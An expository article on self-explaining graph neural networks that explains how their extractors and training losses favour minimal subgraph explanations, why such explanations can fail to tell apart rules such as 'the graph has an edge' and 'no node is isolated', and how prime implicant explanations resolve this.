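# Self-explaining graph neural networks: what their explanations can and cannot express

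## How a graph neural network explains itself

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input, meaning a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of them. Molecules can be represented as graphs, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and so can social networks and road maps. A self-explaining GNN selects part of its input graph, makes a prediction from that part, and presents the part as the explanation. For a molecule that dissolves in water, such a model might return the label "soluble" and a drawing of the molecule with one oxygen atom and one hydrogen atom highlighted.

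Miao, Liu and Li (2022) point out in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* that scientists often care more about the pattern behind a prediction than about the prediction itself. For example, a chemist who knows which groups of atoms produce a property can plan further experiments around them. From 2020 onwards, researchers developed several self-explaining designs for this purpose. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) later gave a formal account of these designs' explanations in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. They showed that popular training methods reward the smallest subgraph that keeps the label, which can leave the explanation ambiguous.

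### Graphs, message passing and pooling

A graph G = (V, E) has a node set V and an edge set E. Each node v has a feature vector x_v, a list of numbers that describes it. In a graph of methanol, CH₃OH, the nodes are the six atoms and the edges are the five bonds. The carbon bonds to three hydrogens and to the oxygen, and the oxygen bonds to the fourth hydrogen. If the features record only the element, in the order carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, then the carbon's vector is (1, 0, 0), each hydrogen's is (0, 1, 0) and the oxygen's is (0, 0, 1).

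A GNN turns these raw vectors into richer ones by message passing. In each round, every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours and combines them with its own:

h_v(new) = q( h_v, { h_u : u is a neighbour of v } ).

Here h_v starts as x_v, and q is a small neural network whose weights the model learns. For simplicity, suppose q only adds. After one round the oxygen holds (1, 1, 1), because it is bonded to one carbon and one hydrogen. The hydrogen on the oxygen holds (0, 1, 1) and each of the other three holds (1, 1, 0), so hydrogens that began with the same vector now differ by position. After a second round the hydrogen on the oxygen holds (1, 2, 2), and the 1 in the first place comes from a carbon two bonds away. Each further round brings in information from nodes one step farther away.

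Graph classification is the task of learning to label whole graphs from examples, each a graph with its correct label. To label a graph, the model must combine all the node vectors into one, usually by taking their sum or mean. This step is called pooling. Summing methanol's six vectors after one round gives (5, 8, 3). A final layer then maps the pooled vector to a probability for each label. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (Tanis, Giannella and colleagues, 2024) describes averaging the node vectors as the simplest way to classify a graph.

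A subgraph R ⊆ G keeps some of the nodes and edges of G, and possibly only some of the features. The O–H group of methanol is a subgraph with two nodes and one edge. It is also a motif, a small pattern of connected nodes whose presence can decide a label. Miao and colleagues use this group as their example because molecules that contain it often dissolve in water. However, the pooled vector (5, 8, 3) does not identify the group, because pooling has added together the contributions of all six atoms. In a real network, several non-linear layers have also mixed those contributions before pooling.

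### Explaining from outside and from within

One response is to train an ordinary GNN and then search for the subgraph that most affects its output. Methods that do this are called post-hoc explainers. The standard example, *GNNExplainer* (2019), works on any GNN without changing its architecture or retraining it.

Miao and colleagues object to explaining a model after it has been trained. The model learned from whole graphs, but a post-hoc explainer feeds it subgraphs, which follow a different distribution. The model may therefore fail to use the information in a good subgraph, and its output then misleads the explainer's search. A more extensive search can also find subgraphs that fit the training labels by chance. They observed this on Mutag, a dataset of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations. Two post-hoc explainers picked good subgraphs during the first five to ten passes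 through the data, while their training loss was still high. Further training lowered the loss but made the explanations much worse.

The same experiments give a rough measure of the gap. On Mutag, chemists' knowledge identifies NO₂ and NH₂ groups as the correct explanation. Each method is scored on how well it ranks the edges of those groups above the rest, with 100 for a perfect ranking and 50 for chance. Three post-hoc explainers averaged between 60 and 63, while GSAT, Miao and colleagues' self-explaining model, averaged 99.6. But DIR, another self-explaining model, averaged 64 and varied widely between runs, so building the explanation into the model did not by itself produce a good one. These scores measure agreement with chemists' expectations, which may differ from what the model used.

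GSAT predicted about as well as a plain network with the same underlying GNN. It reached 96.2% accuracy on handwritten digits converted to graphs, against 95.7% for the plain network, and on a benchmark of molecules that may inhibit HIV their scores were within a quarter of a point. This matters because a common worry about interpretable models is that they make worse predictions.

The larger attraction of the built-in approach is that the explanation is a stage of the GNN's own computation, whereas a post-hoc explanation comes from a second model that explains the first. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* that people generally consider built-in explanations more trustworthy for this reason. How far that trust is justified depends on the details of the computation.

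### From scores to a subgraph to a prediction

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, write the whole model as

f(G) = g(e(G)).

The extractor e maps the input graph G to a subgraph R = e(G). The classifier g maps R to a label. The user receives both the label and R.

In a typical model, the extractor is itself a GNN. It runs message passing over all of G to compute a vector for every node. For each edge (u, v), it joins the vectors of the two end nodes, feeds the result to a small neural network, and maps the output to a relevance score, p_uv, between 0 and 1. Some models score nodes instead of edges, which makes little difference to what follows.

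Two common methods turn edge scores into a subgraph. A threshold keeps every edge whose score exceeds a fixed value, while top-k selection keeps the k highest-scoring edges, whatever their values. Suppose an extractor gives methanol's O–H bond a score of 0.95, its C–O bond 0.70 and each C–H bond 0.10. A threshold of 0.5 returns the chain C–O–H, while top-1 selection returns only the O–H bond. The same scores therefore produce different explanations depending on the cut-off someone chose.

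The classifier then runs its own message passing on what remains, pools the result, and predicts. The extractor and classifier train together, so when the prediction is wrong, the correction passes back through g to e and changes the scores. A hard cut would block the correction, because a tiny change in a score usually doesn't change which edges survive. GSAT avoids this by treating each score as the probability that the edge stays, and choosing at random on every training pass. It uses a smooth approximation to the random choice so that corrections can pass through. GISST instead multiplies each edge by its score, so a low-scoring edge carries a weak message. A bond with a score of 0.10 therefore still has some influence on the classifier, even though a threshold of 0.5 hides it from the user.

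Theoretical work usually avoids this complication by assuming a hard extractor, whose scores take only two values, so that each edge is clearly in or out of the explanation. The upper value is 1, and the lower value is 0 in some models and a constant r in others because of their training losses.

Even when a hard extractor passes only R to the classifier, the extractor e uses all of G to choose R. The architecture therefore guarantees that the label follows from R, but does not constrain why e selected R.

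### Three training losses

Training on accuracy alone would not produce useful explanations. An extractor that gave every edge a score of 1 would pass the whole graph to the classifier, which could then predict as well as an ordinary GNN, but the explanation would be the entire input. Each model therefore minimises the sum of the cross-entropy L, which is small when the model assigns high probability to the correct label, and a penalty on the relevance scores.

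**GISST.** The penalty that Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* has a size term and an entropy term. In the form that applies to edges, averaged over the |E| edges of a graph, the loss is

L + (λ₁/|E|) Σ p_uv + (λ₂/|E|) Σ H(p_uv), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The size term penalises high scores, so an edge keeps one only if the classifier would do noticeably worse without that edge. The entropy H(p) is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so penalising it pushes scores towards 0 or 1. (Lin and colleagues print the entropy term without its leading minus sign, but the effect they describe requires it.) The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term weighs against accuracy. GISST also scores individual node features and penalises those scores in the same way.

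GISST has an unusually simple extractor, which scores each edge from the raw features of its two end nodes, with no message passing beforehand. The three C–H bonds in methanol therefore get the same score, which does no harm. But if all the nodes in a graph have the same features, every edge gets the same score, and the extractor cannot single out a cycle or star. In their 2025 experiments, Azzolin and colleagues left GISST out of two synthetic tasks that involve motifs because it could not extract meaningful explanations for them.

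**GSAT.** The loss of Miao and colleagues charges each edge for departing from a fixed number r between 0 and 1, the prior:

L + β Σ [ p_uv log(p_uv / r) + (1 − p_uv) log((1 − p_uv) / (1 − r)) ].

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares two coins, one that lands heads with probability p_uv and one with probability r, and it is zero when p_uv = r. With the default r = 0.7, an edge that doesn't help the prediction settles at a score of 0.7 and is dropped at random in about three of every ten training passes. The classifier cannot rely on an edge that is often missing, so if the prediction depends on an edge, the cross-entropy pushes its score up towards 1, where the edge is always present, despite the higher penalty.

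The formula comes from the information bottleneck, which keeps as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the input. Miao and colleagues prefer it to a size penalty because the patterns that matter vary so much in size. For example, the groups they list as making a molecule insoluble include a single chlorine atom and C₁₀H₉. The formula also makes a GSAT score hard to interpret without knowing r. If r is 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 would keep all the edges resting at that value, so the explanation consists of the highest-ranking edges.

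**SMGNN.** The "simple modular" GNN comes from the 2025 paper by Azzolin and colleagues, who wanted to repair GISST's weak extractor. They took the extractor from GSAT, with its message passing, and trained it with GISST's size and entropy penalties. Tai and colleagues give the loss in a shorter form that has the size penalty only:

L + β |R| / |G|,

where |R| is the sum of the edge scores and |G| is the number of edges in the input. For a hard extractor with scores of 0 and 1 the two versions agree, because the entropy term is then zero.

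The penalties are easiest to compare for a single edge. The values below omit the weights λ and β and use natural logarithms.

| Penalty on one edge | score 0 | score 0.5 | score 0.7 | score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (GISST, SMGNN) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Entropy (GISST, original SMGNN) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Departure from r = 0.7 (GSAT) | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.36 |

Completely removing an irrelevant edge minimizes that edge's contribution to a size penalty but maximizes its contribution to GSAT's penalty.

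The weights must be chosen carefully in every case. With a weight of zero, the penalty has no effect and the explanation can be the whole graph. Too high a weight makes the explanations tiny, and the model no longer predicts well. Tai and colleagues tested this for SMGNN on a synthetic dataset in which one of two motifs decides the label. Accuracy stayed at about 95% to 97% under weak penalties, then fell to roughly 93% at β = 0.5 and 81% at β = 1.

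DIR, the model in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), keeps a fixed share of a graph's edges, choosing those with the highest scores, instead of using a size penalty. If the share is 40%, it always keeps two of methanol's five bonds. Some newer models don't select a subgraph. These include the additive networks that *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) lists as alternative forms of explanation.

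### Two classifiers in logical notation

It is hard to tell whether an explanation of a trained network is right, because nobody knows exactly what the network computes. Formal analyses therefore use classifiers that can be written down in full, in first-order logic. The variables x and y stand for nodes, E(x, y) means that an edge joins x and y, ∃ means "there exists", and ∀ means "for every". A complete sentence in this logic is either true or false of a given graph, so it can act as a classifier that labels a graph positive if the sentence is true and negative otherwise.

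Azzolin and colleagues build much of their 2025 analysis on two such sentences:

- ∃x ∃y E(x, y): there are nodes x and y with an edge between them. The graph has an edge.
- ∀x ∃y E(x, y): every node x has some node y to which an edge joins it. No node is isolated.

A GNN can check whether a graph has an edge and whether it has an isolated node. One round of message passing can count each node's neighbours. If these counts sum to more than zero, the graph has an edge. If the GNN instead assigns 1 to each node with no neighbours and 0 to every other node, a sum of zero means that no node is isolated.

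One classifier checks that the graph has an edge, the other that no node is isolated, and both give methanol the positive label. If we delete the bond between oxygen and hydrogen but keep both atoms, the first classifier still gives the positive label because four edges remain, but the second gives the negative label because the hydrogen is now isolated. Changing the first classifier's label would require deleting all five bonds, since a single edge anywhere in the graph is enough for a positive label, whereas the second classifier requires every node to have an edge.

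Suppose a self-explaining GNN has learned one of these two rules, and its user does not know which. The user supplies a graph and receives a positive label and a highlighted subgraph R, from which the classifier g actually derived the label. What can the user learn about f from R?

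## Minimal explanations and why they can be ambiguous

The user may be unable to tell from R which of the two rules the model follows. Azzolin and colleagues proved this in 2025 for an idealised version of models such as GISST and GSAT. The losses of these models favour the smallest subgraph that keeps the label, which can be the same for models that follow different rules.

We will call "the graph has an edge" the edge rule and "no node is isolated" the isolation rule.

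### What makes an explanation minimal

Let f be a classifier and G a graph with the label f(G). A subgraph R is a minimal explanation of that label if:

1. R ⊆ G,
2. f(R) = f(G), and
3. no R′ ⊆ G has both |R′| < |R| and f(R′) = f(G).

In other words, R is a part of the input that gets the same label on its own, and no smaller part does. The size |R| can count nodes, edges, features or a combination. Azzolin and colleagues called such explanations "trivial explanations" in February 2025 and renamed them when they revised the paper that June.

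In Condition 2, R goes through the whole model, including the extractor, so f(R) = g(e(R)). This differs from g(R), the label the classifier computes directly from R. When R = e(G), g(R) equals f(G) by construction, so checking whether they match would always pass.

Condition 3 compares R with every other part of G, including parts that do not overlap with R. Suppose a model labels a graph positive if it contains a triangle or a square, and a graph contains one of each in separate places. The square gets the positive label on its own, and would lose it if we removed any edge. But the square is not a minimal explanation, because it has four edges and the triangle has three. A user who saw only the triangle would not learn that the square is also enough for a positive label.

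A prediction can have many minimal explanations. Under the edge rule, each of methanol's five bonds is a minimal explanation of the positive label. We write ME(f, G) for the set of all minimal explanations of f(G).

### Why the losses favour the smallest subgraph

Azzolin and colleagues proved that the average loss over all graphs is as low as possible exactly when e(G) is a minimal explanation of f(G) for every G. They assumed that the extractor is hard, that f gives the true label to every graph, including any fragment the extractor might select, and that g also gives the true label to any graph it receives directly.

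The proof starts from the penalties, which a hard extractor turns into a count of edges. In GISST, the entropy term is then zero, and the size term adds up to

(λ₁/|E|) · |R|.

In GSAT, an edge in R costs log(1/r), and an edge outside R, whose score is r, costs nothing. The total is

β · |R| · log(1/r).

Since r is below 1, log(1/r) is positive. For a given graph, each penalty is therefore a positive constant times |R|.

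Let y be the true label of G. Because f is always right, the cross-entropy is at its lowest, and the extractor must have chosen an R for which g(R) = y. Both g and f give R its true label, so g(R) = f(R). The extractor can therefore choose only subgraphs with f(R) = f(G), which is condition 2. Of these, those with the fewest edges have the lowest penalty, which is condition 3. A model with the lowest possible loss thus outputs minimal explanations.

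Conversely, if e(G) is a minimal explanation for every G, the cross-entropy is at its lowest and no smaller subgraph keeps the label, so no other choice of R could reduce the penalty. The same argument applies to SMGNN, which uses GISST's penalties, and to LRI and GMT, two later models that use GSAT's.

To show how strongly the penalties favour a small R, the table gives the penalty for keeping one, two or three edges of a triangle under the edge rule, with r = 0.5 for GSAT.

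| Edges in R | Label of R | GISST penalty | GSAT penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.33 λ₁ | 0.69 β |
| 2 | positive | 0.67 λ₁ | 1.39 β |
| 3 | positive | 1.00 λ₁ | 2.08 β |

All three choices give the right label, so the cross-entropy is the same in each row, and a single edge adds a third as much to the loss as the whole triangle. With GSAT's default r of 0.7, each edge adds less, but the ratio stays the same. The loss is the same whichever of the three edges the model returns.

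The table would be the same under the isolation rule. A subgraph made of one edge and its two end nodes has no isolated node, because it does not include the triangle's third node.

### What the assumptions do

Requiring perfect accuracy removes the cross-entropy from the comparison. Without that condition, a model under a heavy size penalty could lower its total loss by dropping edges it needs and getting some labels wrong. The drop in SMGNN's accuracy under such a penalty is an example of this trade-off.

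With hard scores, the penalty is a count of edges. If a model could give an edge a score of 0.3, it could use that edge for less than the full penalty, and the subgraph with the fewest edges might no longer have the lowest penalty. The proof for GSAT also assumes that the classifier receives only R. But in practice, edges with a score of r = 0.5 still reach the classifier in half of the training passes.

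The argument depends most on the assumption that g is right about fragments. It means that if G has a positive label under the edge rule, R must itself contain an edge. In a real model, training shapes g and e together, and they can converge on an R that serves only as a signal between them, so R need not satisfy the rule. The assumption that f is right about fragments is also strong, because training does not directly check how f labels fragments that are not in the training set, such as a lone O–H bond.

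The proof also assumes that the extractor can pick any subgraph, but real extractors sometimes cannot. If the three nodes of a triangle have the same features, message passing gives them the same vector. The three edges then get the same score, and a threshold keeps all of them or none. The extractor can return a single edge only if the node features differ or top-k selection breaks the tie arbitrarily. This problem does not arise for methanol's O–H bond, because it is the only O–H bond in the molecule.

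Finally, R must be non-empty. The isolation rule is vacuously true of a graph with no nodes, so without this condition the empty subgraph would be the rule's smallest positive explanation. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) state the condition explicitly for a related theorem.

### A test for informative explanations

An explanation should give the user information about the model beyond the label. Azzolin and colleagues turn this into a test. If two classifiers label at least one graph differently, there should also be at least one graph for which their labels match but their explanations differ.

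The test considers only graphs that the classifiers label alike, because the labels already distinguish them on any other graph. It is a very weak test, since two classifiers' explanations need to differ on only one such graph to pass, even if they are identical on a million others. Failing it means that, for some pair of classifiers, the explanations never help distinguish the two when the labels match.

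The test is the counterpart of implementation invariance, an older requirement that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Under implementation invariance, two networks that always give the same outputs should get the same explanations, however different they are inside. Under this test, networks whose outputs sometimes differ should sometimes get different explanations.

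### Two rules with the same explanations

Minimal explanations fail the test. Azzolin and colleagues proved that there are two distinct classifiers f₁ and f₂ such that

ME(f₁, G) = ME(f₂, G) for every G with f₁(G) = f₂(G).

The proof uses the edge rule as f₁ and the isolation rule as f₂. Graphs with at least one node fall into three groups, depending on how many of their nodes are isolated.

| Graph | Edge rule | Isolation rule | Minimal explanations |
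|---|---|---|---|
| No node is isolated | positive | positive | any single edge, for both rules |
| Some nodes are isolated, but not all | positive | negative | any single edge for the edge rule, any single node for the isolation rule |
| Every node is isolated | negative | negative | any single node, for both rules |

The middle row shows that the rules are distinct. The proof needs the other two rows, where the labels agree.

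In a graph that both rules label positive, such as methanol, any single edge with its two end nodes is also positive under both rules. The edge rule labels it positive because it has an edge, and the isolation rule does so because each end node has the other as a neighbour. Anything smaller is a lone node, which both rules label negative. So for both rules, the minimal explanations are exactly the single edges of the graph.

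A graph that both rules label negative has no edges. Any one of its nodes, taken alone, is also negative under both rules, and no non-empty subgraph is smaller. So for both rules, the minimal explanations are exactly the single nodes. This completes the proof. (An extractor that scores edges cannot return a lone node, so the negative case applies to extractors that score nodes.)

The result may seem odd, since deleting methanol's O–H bond changes the isolation rule's label but not the edge rule's. Deleting the bond keeps all the atoms, so its hydrogen is left with no neighbour. But selecting the O–H bond as R discards the carbon and the other three hydrogens along with their bonds, so no isolated atom remains. A stricter definition, which also requires the label to stay the same whatever else of G is added back, separates the two rules.

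The theorem compares sets of minimal explanations, but a user receives only one explanation from the set. One trained model might well highlight the O–H bond in methanol and another the C–O bond. The user could not infer from this that the models follow different rules, or which model follows which rule, because each bond is a minimal explanation under both rules.

### The isolated node that the explanation may miss

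Minimal explanations can also be misleading when the user already knows the rule. For example, suppose a graph has three nodes, u₁, u₂ and u₃, and one edge, between u₁ and u₂. The isolation rule labels this graph negative because u₃ has no neighbour, so a user would expect u₃ as the explanation.

However, the subgraph that contains only u₁ is also negative. It leaves out u₂, which was the only neighbour that u₁ had. The same is true of u₂ with the roles reversed. All three single nodes keep the negative label, and they are all the same size:

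ME(f, G) = { {u₁}, {u₂}, {u₃} }.

If the extractor scores nodes, GISST's size penalty is λ₁/3 for each of these choices. The loss is therefore no lower when the model selects the node that breaks the rule.

Suppose the nodes are villages, the edges are roads, and the model predicts whether every village has a road. The model may correctly answer no, but its explanation may highlight a village that does have a road. A planner who relied on this explanation would look for the problem in the wrong place. The number of minimal explanations also grows with the graph. If one village out of 100 has no road, there are 100 minimal explanations, and only one of them highlights that village.

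The network's structure can sometimes break a tie in the loss. If all three nodes have the same features, u₁ and u₂ have identical surroundings and get identical scores, so a threshold keeps both or neither. Keeping only u₁ and u₂ would also keep the edge between them and give the wrong label, so the correct choice with the lowest loss is u₃ alone. But if u₁ and u₂ have different features, as atoms of different elements do, the extractor can keep either one alone, and the tie returns.

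### Pooling explanations over many graphs

One might hope that a large collection of explanations would reveal what a single explanation does not. Some methods do build a description of a whole model in this way, by gathering its explanations for individual graphs and summarising them. For the edge rule and the isolation rule, this doesn't help. Let Ω(y) be the set of all graphs to which both rules give the label y. Since the minimal explanations match on each of these graphs, their unions match too:

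⋃ ME(f₁, G) = ⋃ ME(f₂, G), with both unions taken over all G in Ω(y).

If the nodes have no features, the pooled explanation of the positive label is one edge, found repeatedly, and the pooled explanation of the negative label is one node. Counting how often each explanation occurs would not help either, because the sets of possible explanations already match for each graph.

Including the graphs where the rules disagree changes little. On those graphs, the edge rule still produces single edges with a positive label, and the isolation rule still produces single nodes with a negative label. Each model's full collection would therefore consist of single edges for "positive" and single nodes for "negative".

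The labels are more useful here. The graph with nodes u₁, u₂ and u₃ is positive under the edge rule and negative under the isolation rule, so a user who submitted it could tell from the label alone which rule the model follows. But the user would need to have both rules in mind already to know to try this graph, and one purpose of an explanation is to suggest such rules.

### How far the result reaches

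Azzolin and colleagues prove that there is a pair of classifiers that minimal explanations can't distinguish, but they don't show whether such pairs are common. The edge rule and the isolation rule may be an unusual pair, and minimal explanations may distinguish most other rules.

The same reasoning extends to a large class of rules. Any classifier f that labels graphs positive or negative has a companion f*, which labels a graph positive if f labels the graph or any non-empty part of it positive. The companion of the isolation rule is the edge rule, because a graph has a part with no isolated nodes exactly when it has an edge.

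Suppose f and f* both label G positive, and define a subgraph's size as its total number of nodes and edges. Every subgraph positive under f is also positive under f*. Every subgraph positive under f* contains one that is positive under f, and the contained subgraph is smaller unless the two are the same. The smallest positive subgraphs are therefore the same for f and f*. If both classifiers label G negative, every subgraph of G is negative under both, so the minimal explanations for both are the single nodes.

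So f and f* have the same minimal explanations on every graph they label alike. They differ whenever adding nodes or edges to some positive graph can make it negative under f. Minimal explanations therefore cannot distinguish any such rule f from f*.

Whether the ambiguity matters in practice depends on what else the user knows. In 2026, Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT on random graphs of red and blue nodes, each with one green and one violet node added. A graph was labeled positive if it had more blue nodes than red ones. GSAT reached 100% accuracy. In the training run whose scores they plot, it selected roughly one blue node in each positive graph and one red node in each negative graph.

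These are minimal explanations because a single blue node is itself a graph with more blue than red, and a single red node is not. The green node would also be a minimal explanation for the negative label, because a graph with no red or blue nodes does not have more blue than red. A single blue node is also a minimal explanation for this majority rule's companion, "there is a blue node". A user could reject the companion rule after seeing one negative graph that contains a blue node, but that evidence would come from the label, and the highlighted node would add nothing to it.

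This run is also relevant to the objection that real extractors are not hard, because GSAT can output any score between 0 and 1 and its result was still close to what the theorem predicts. Azzolin and colleagues defend the assumption of a hard extractor as describing one that is fully confident about what is relevant. They add that existing designs already push scores towards the extremes, for example through top-k selection or an entropy penalty. Still, one run on one synthetic dataset is limited support, and intermediate scores cause other problems.

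Other results from the same experiments fit the theorem less well. On a set of film-review sentences converted to graphs, GSAT reached 84% accuracy but returned the entire graph as its explanation, which is about as far from minimal as possible. The theorem describes models that reach the minimum loss and perfect accuracy, and a trained model may reach neither.

The published abstract of the 2025 paper limits the claim to "some popular" self-explaining GNNs, whereas the first version applied it to these models in general. Azzolin and colleagues had good reason to narrow it. DIR and SUNNY, a model from 2024, keep a fixed share of the graph instead of minimising the size of the explanation, so the loss theorem does not apply to them.

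Fixing the size does not remove the ambiguity in the running example, though. If DIR keeps two of methanol's five bonds, there are ten possible pairs. Each pair, with its end atoms, contains an edge and has no isolated node, so it keeps the positive label under both rules. Accuracy alone would therefore not lead the model to choose different bonds under the two rules.

Azzolin and colleagues also expect their findings to apply to many post-hoc explainers, including GNNExplainer, because these too search for the smallest subgraph that accounts for a prediction. They did not prove this, but if they are right, switching from a self-explaining model to such an explainer would not remove the ambiguity.

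## Prime implicant explanations and the tasks where minimal ones are enough

A minimal explanation only has to preserve the label when taken by itself, as methanol's O–H bond does under the isolation rule. A prime implicant explanation must also preserve the label when any discarded parts of the graph are added back. Azzolin and colleagues applied this older idea from logic to graphs in 2025. They showed that it can distinguish the edge rule from the isolation rule, and that minimal explanations already meet the stricter standard for one important family of tasks.

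### The definition and its origin in logic

A subgraph R is a prime implicant explanation of the label f(G) if:

1. R ⊆ G,
2. f(R′) = f(G) for every R′ with R ⊆ R′ ⊆ G, and
3. no proper subgraph of R satisfies conditions 1 and 2.

We call a subgraph that satisfies condition 2 sufficient. Condition 3 compares R only with its own parts, whereas a minimal explanation has to be the smallest subgraph that keeps the label. The earlier model labels a graph positive if it contains a triangle or a square. In a graph with one of each, the square is a prime implicant explanation even though the triangle is smaller. We write PI(f, G) for the set of all prime implicant explanations of f(G).

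The term "prime implicant" comes from Boolean logic. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have both a job and savings, or who have a co-signer. An implicant is a set of facts that guarantees approval, and it is prime if every fact in it is needed. This rule has two prime implicants, {job, savings} and {co-signer}. The set {job, co-signer} also guarantees approval, but it is not prime because the job is unnecessary.

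Shih, Choi and Darwiche applied the idea to classifiers in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018). Later work often calls prime implicant explanations "sufficient reasons" or "abductive explanations". *FAME* (2026), a paper on neural networks for images, places them in formal explainability, a field where explanations come with mathematical guarantees.

The full set of prime implicants identifies a propositional formula. All the facts about an approved applicant together guarantee approval, and removing them one at a time, for as long as the rest still guarantee it, leaves a prime implicant. Every approved applicant therefore satisfies at least one prime implicant. No rejected applicant satisfies any, since each prime implicant guarantees approval. Joining all the prime implicants with "or" thus gives a formula that is true of exactly the approved applicants.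 The full set is needed because a smallest explanation can leave out part of the formula. For an applicant with a job, savings and a co-signer, the smallest explanation is {co-signer}, which is only half of the lender's rule.

This result does not carry over directly to graphs. In the lender's case, facts outside the explanation can take any value. In the graph definition, only parts of G can be added back to R, so the guarantee does not extend to other graphs that contain R.

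### The two rules on a triangle

An example is a triangle with nodes a, b and c, where a subgraph can keep a node without its edges. Under the edge rule, the edge ab is sufficient, because the graph still has that edge whichever other parts are added back. The prime implicant explanations are the three single edges, which are also the minimal explanations.

Under the isolation rule, ab alone also gets the positive label. But if c returns without its edges, c is isolated and the label becomes negative, so ab is not sufficient. The two edges ab and bc touch all three nodes, and no returning part can isolate a node that already has an edge. Neither edge can be dropped, so the pair is a prime implicant explanation. The full sets are:

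- edge rule: {ab}, {bc}, {ca}
- isolation rule: {ab, bc}, {bc, ca}, {ca, ab}

The two rules now have different explanations for a graph that they label alike, which minimal explanations never achieve for this pair.

In methanol the difference is larger. Each hydrogen has only one bond, so a sufficient subgraph for the isolation rule must include all three C–H bonds and the O–H bond. These four bonds also touch the carbon and the oxygen, so they form the only prime implicant explanation. It leaves out the C–O bond, whose removal would isolate no atom. A model that follows the edge rule would return only one bond.

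Prime implicants also correct the misleading explanation in the village example, where u₁ and u₂ share a road, u₃ has none, and any of the three can be the minimal explanation. {u₁} is not sufficient, because adding back u₂ and the road leaves no village isolated and makes the label positive. The village u₃ stays isolated whatever is added back, so {u₃} is sufficient and is the only prime implicant explanation. Likewise, if exactly one of 100 villages has no road, that village is the only prime implicant explanation.

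### When a minimal explanation is already a prime implicant

Azzolin and colleagues proved that, for a positive graph, every minimal explanation is a prime implicant explanation if the classifier is purely existential. This means that its rule has the form

∃x₁ … ∃x_k Φ(x₁, …, x_k),

where Φ contains no further "there exists" or "for every". The edge rule has this form, and so do tests for a motif. For example, a graph contains a star with three arms if

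∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w ( E(x, y) ∧ E(x, z) ∧ E(x, w) ∧ x, y, z and w are all different ).

The last condition matters because otherwise y, z and w could all be the same node, and a single edge would satisfy the formula.

The proof takes a minimal explanation R of a positive graph G and checks the three conditions.

1. R is a subgraph of G by definition.
2. R is positive, so it contains nodes a₁, …, a_k for which Φ is true. Any larger subgraph R′ of G still contains these nodes, so R′ is positive too.
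3. A proper subgraph of R is smaller than R. If it were sufficient it would be positive, and R would not be a minimal explanation.

For the star, this means that once the graph contains a centre and three arms, restoring other parts of the graph cannot remove them. An ideally trained GISST or GSAT model would therefore give a provably sufficient explanation on such a task, although neither loss includes a term for sufficiency. Azzolin and colleagues consider this family of tasks narrow but important. Much research on GNN explanations assumes a motif decides the label, and chemists keep catalogues of groups of atoms that signal toxicity.

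The converse of the theorem is false. In the example with a triangle and a square, the rule is existential and both shapes are prime implicant explanations, but only the triangle is a minimal one. The two sets of explanations coincide when the rule tests for a single motif, because all copies of the motif have the same size.

The theorem also concerns the rule the model has learned, which may differ from the rule behind the labels. If NO₂ groups determine the labels in a dataset but a network has learned to classify by whether carbon atoms outnumber the other atoms, the theorem does not cover that network's explanations.

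### A formula that tests the proof

Step 2 of the proof depends on an assumption about what counts as a subgraph. Consider the existential rule "some two distinct nodes are not linked":

∃x ∃y ( x ≠ y ∧ ¬E(x, y) ).

Let G be the path a–b–c, which is positive because no edge joins a and c. If a subgraph can drop edges freely, the nodes a and b without their edge form a minimal explanation, because they are also positive and no smaller subgraph is. But adding the edge ab back makes the label negative, so this minimal explanation is not a prime implicant explanation, even though the rule is purely existential.

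Deleting an edge causes the problem because it can make ¬E(x, y) true. The proof works if subgraphs must be node-induced, meaning that they keep every edge of G between their chosen nodes. Then the subgraph on a and b includes their edge and is negative, while the subgraph on a and c is positive, and a and c remain unlinked whatever parts of G are added back. In the proof sketch in the February 2025 version of their paper, Azzolin and colleagues describe R as induced by its nodes, but they do not repeat this in the full proof. Their general definition also lets a subgraph drop node features, which causes the same problem for a rule such as "some node is not red", because a red node without its colour would satisfy it.

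However, the triangle no longer separates the edge rule from the isolation rule if all subgraphs are node-induced. When c returns to ab, it brings both of its edges and is never isolated. The choice of subgraphs therefore affects both results:

| A subgraph consists of | Isolation rule on a triangle | Does the theorem hold for "some two nodes are not linked"? |
|---|---|---|
| any nodes, with any of the edges among them | pairs of edges | no |
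| any nodes, with all the edges among them | single edges | yes |
| any edges, with their end nodes | single edges | no |

A longer path resolves the conflict, because on it node-induced subgraphs allow both the theorem and the separation of the two rules. In the path a–b–c–d, each of the three edges is a prime implicant explanation under the edge rule. Under the isolation rule, only the edge bc is sufficient, since a and d each have a neighbour in it. The edge ab fails because d can be added back without c and be isolated, and cd fails because a can be added back without b.

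The third row matters in practice because most extractors score edges and return them with their end nodes, so the subgraphs they return never have isolated nodes. If the definition allowed only such subgraphs, the two rules would have the same prime implicant explanations on every graph that both label positive.

For rules that only require certain edges and features to be present, such as the star, the theorem holds for all three kinds of subgraph. If a rule also requires an edge to be absent, such as "a ring of four atoms with no bond across it", the theorem holds only for node-induced subgraphs.

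### Graphs without the motif

The theorem covers only positive graphs. Suppose a model tests for an O–H group and gives methane, CH₄, a negative label. Every part of methane also lacks the group, so any single atom is both a minimal explanation and a prime implicant explanation. But both kinds of explanation select only parts that are in the input. A chemist who sees a highlighted hydrogen atom can't tell from it that the label is due to the missing O–H group.

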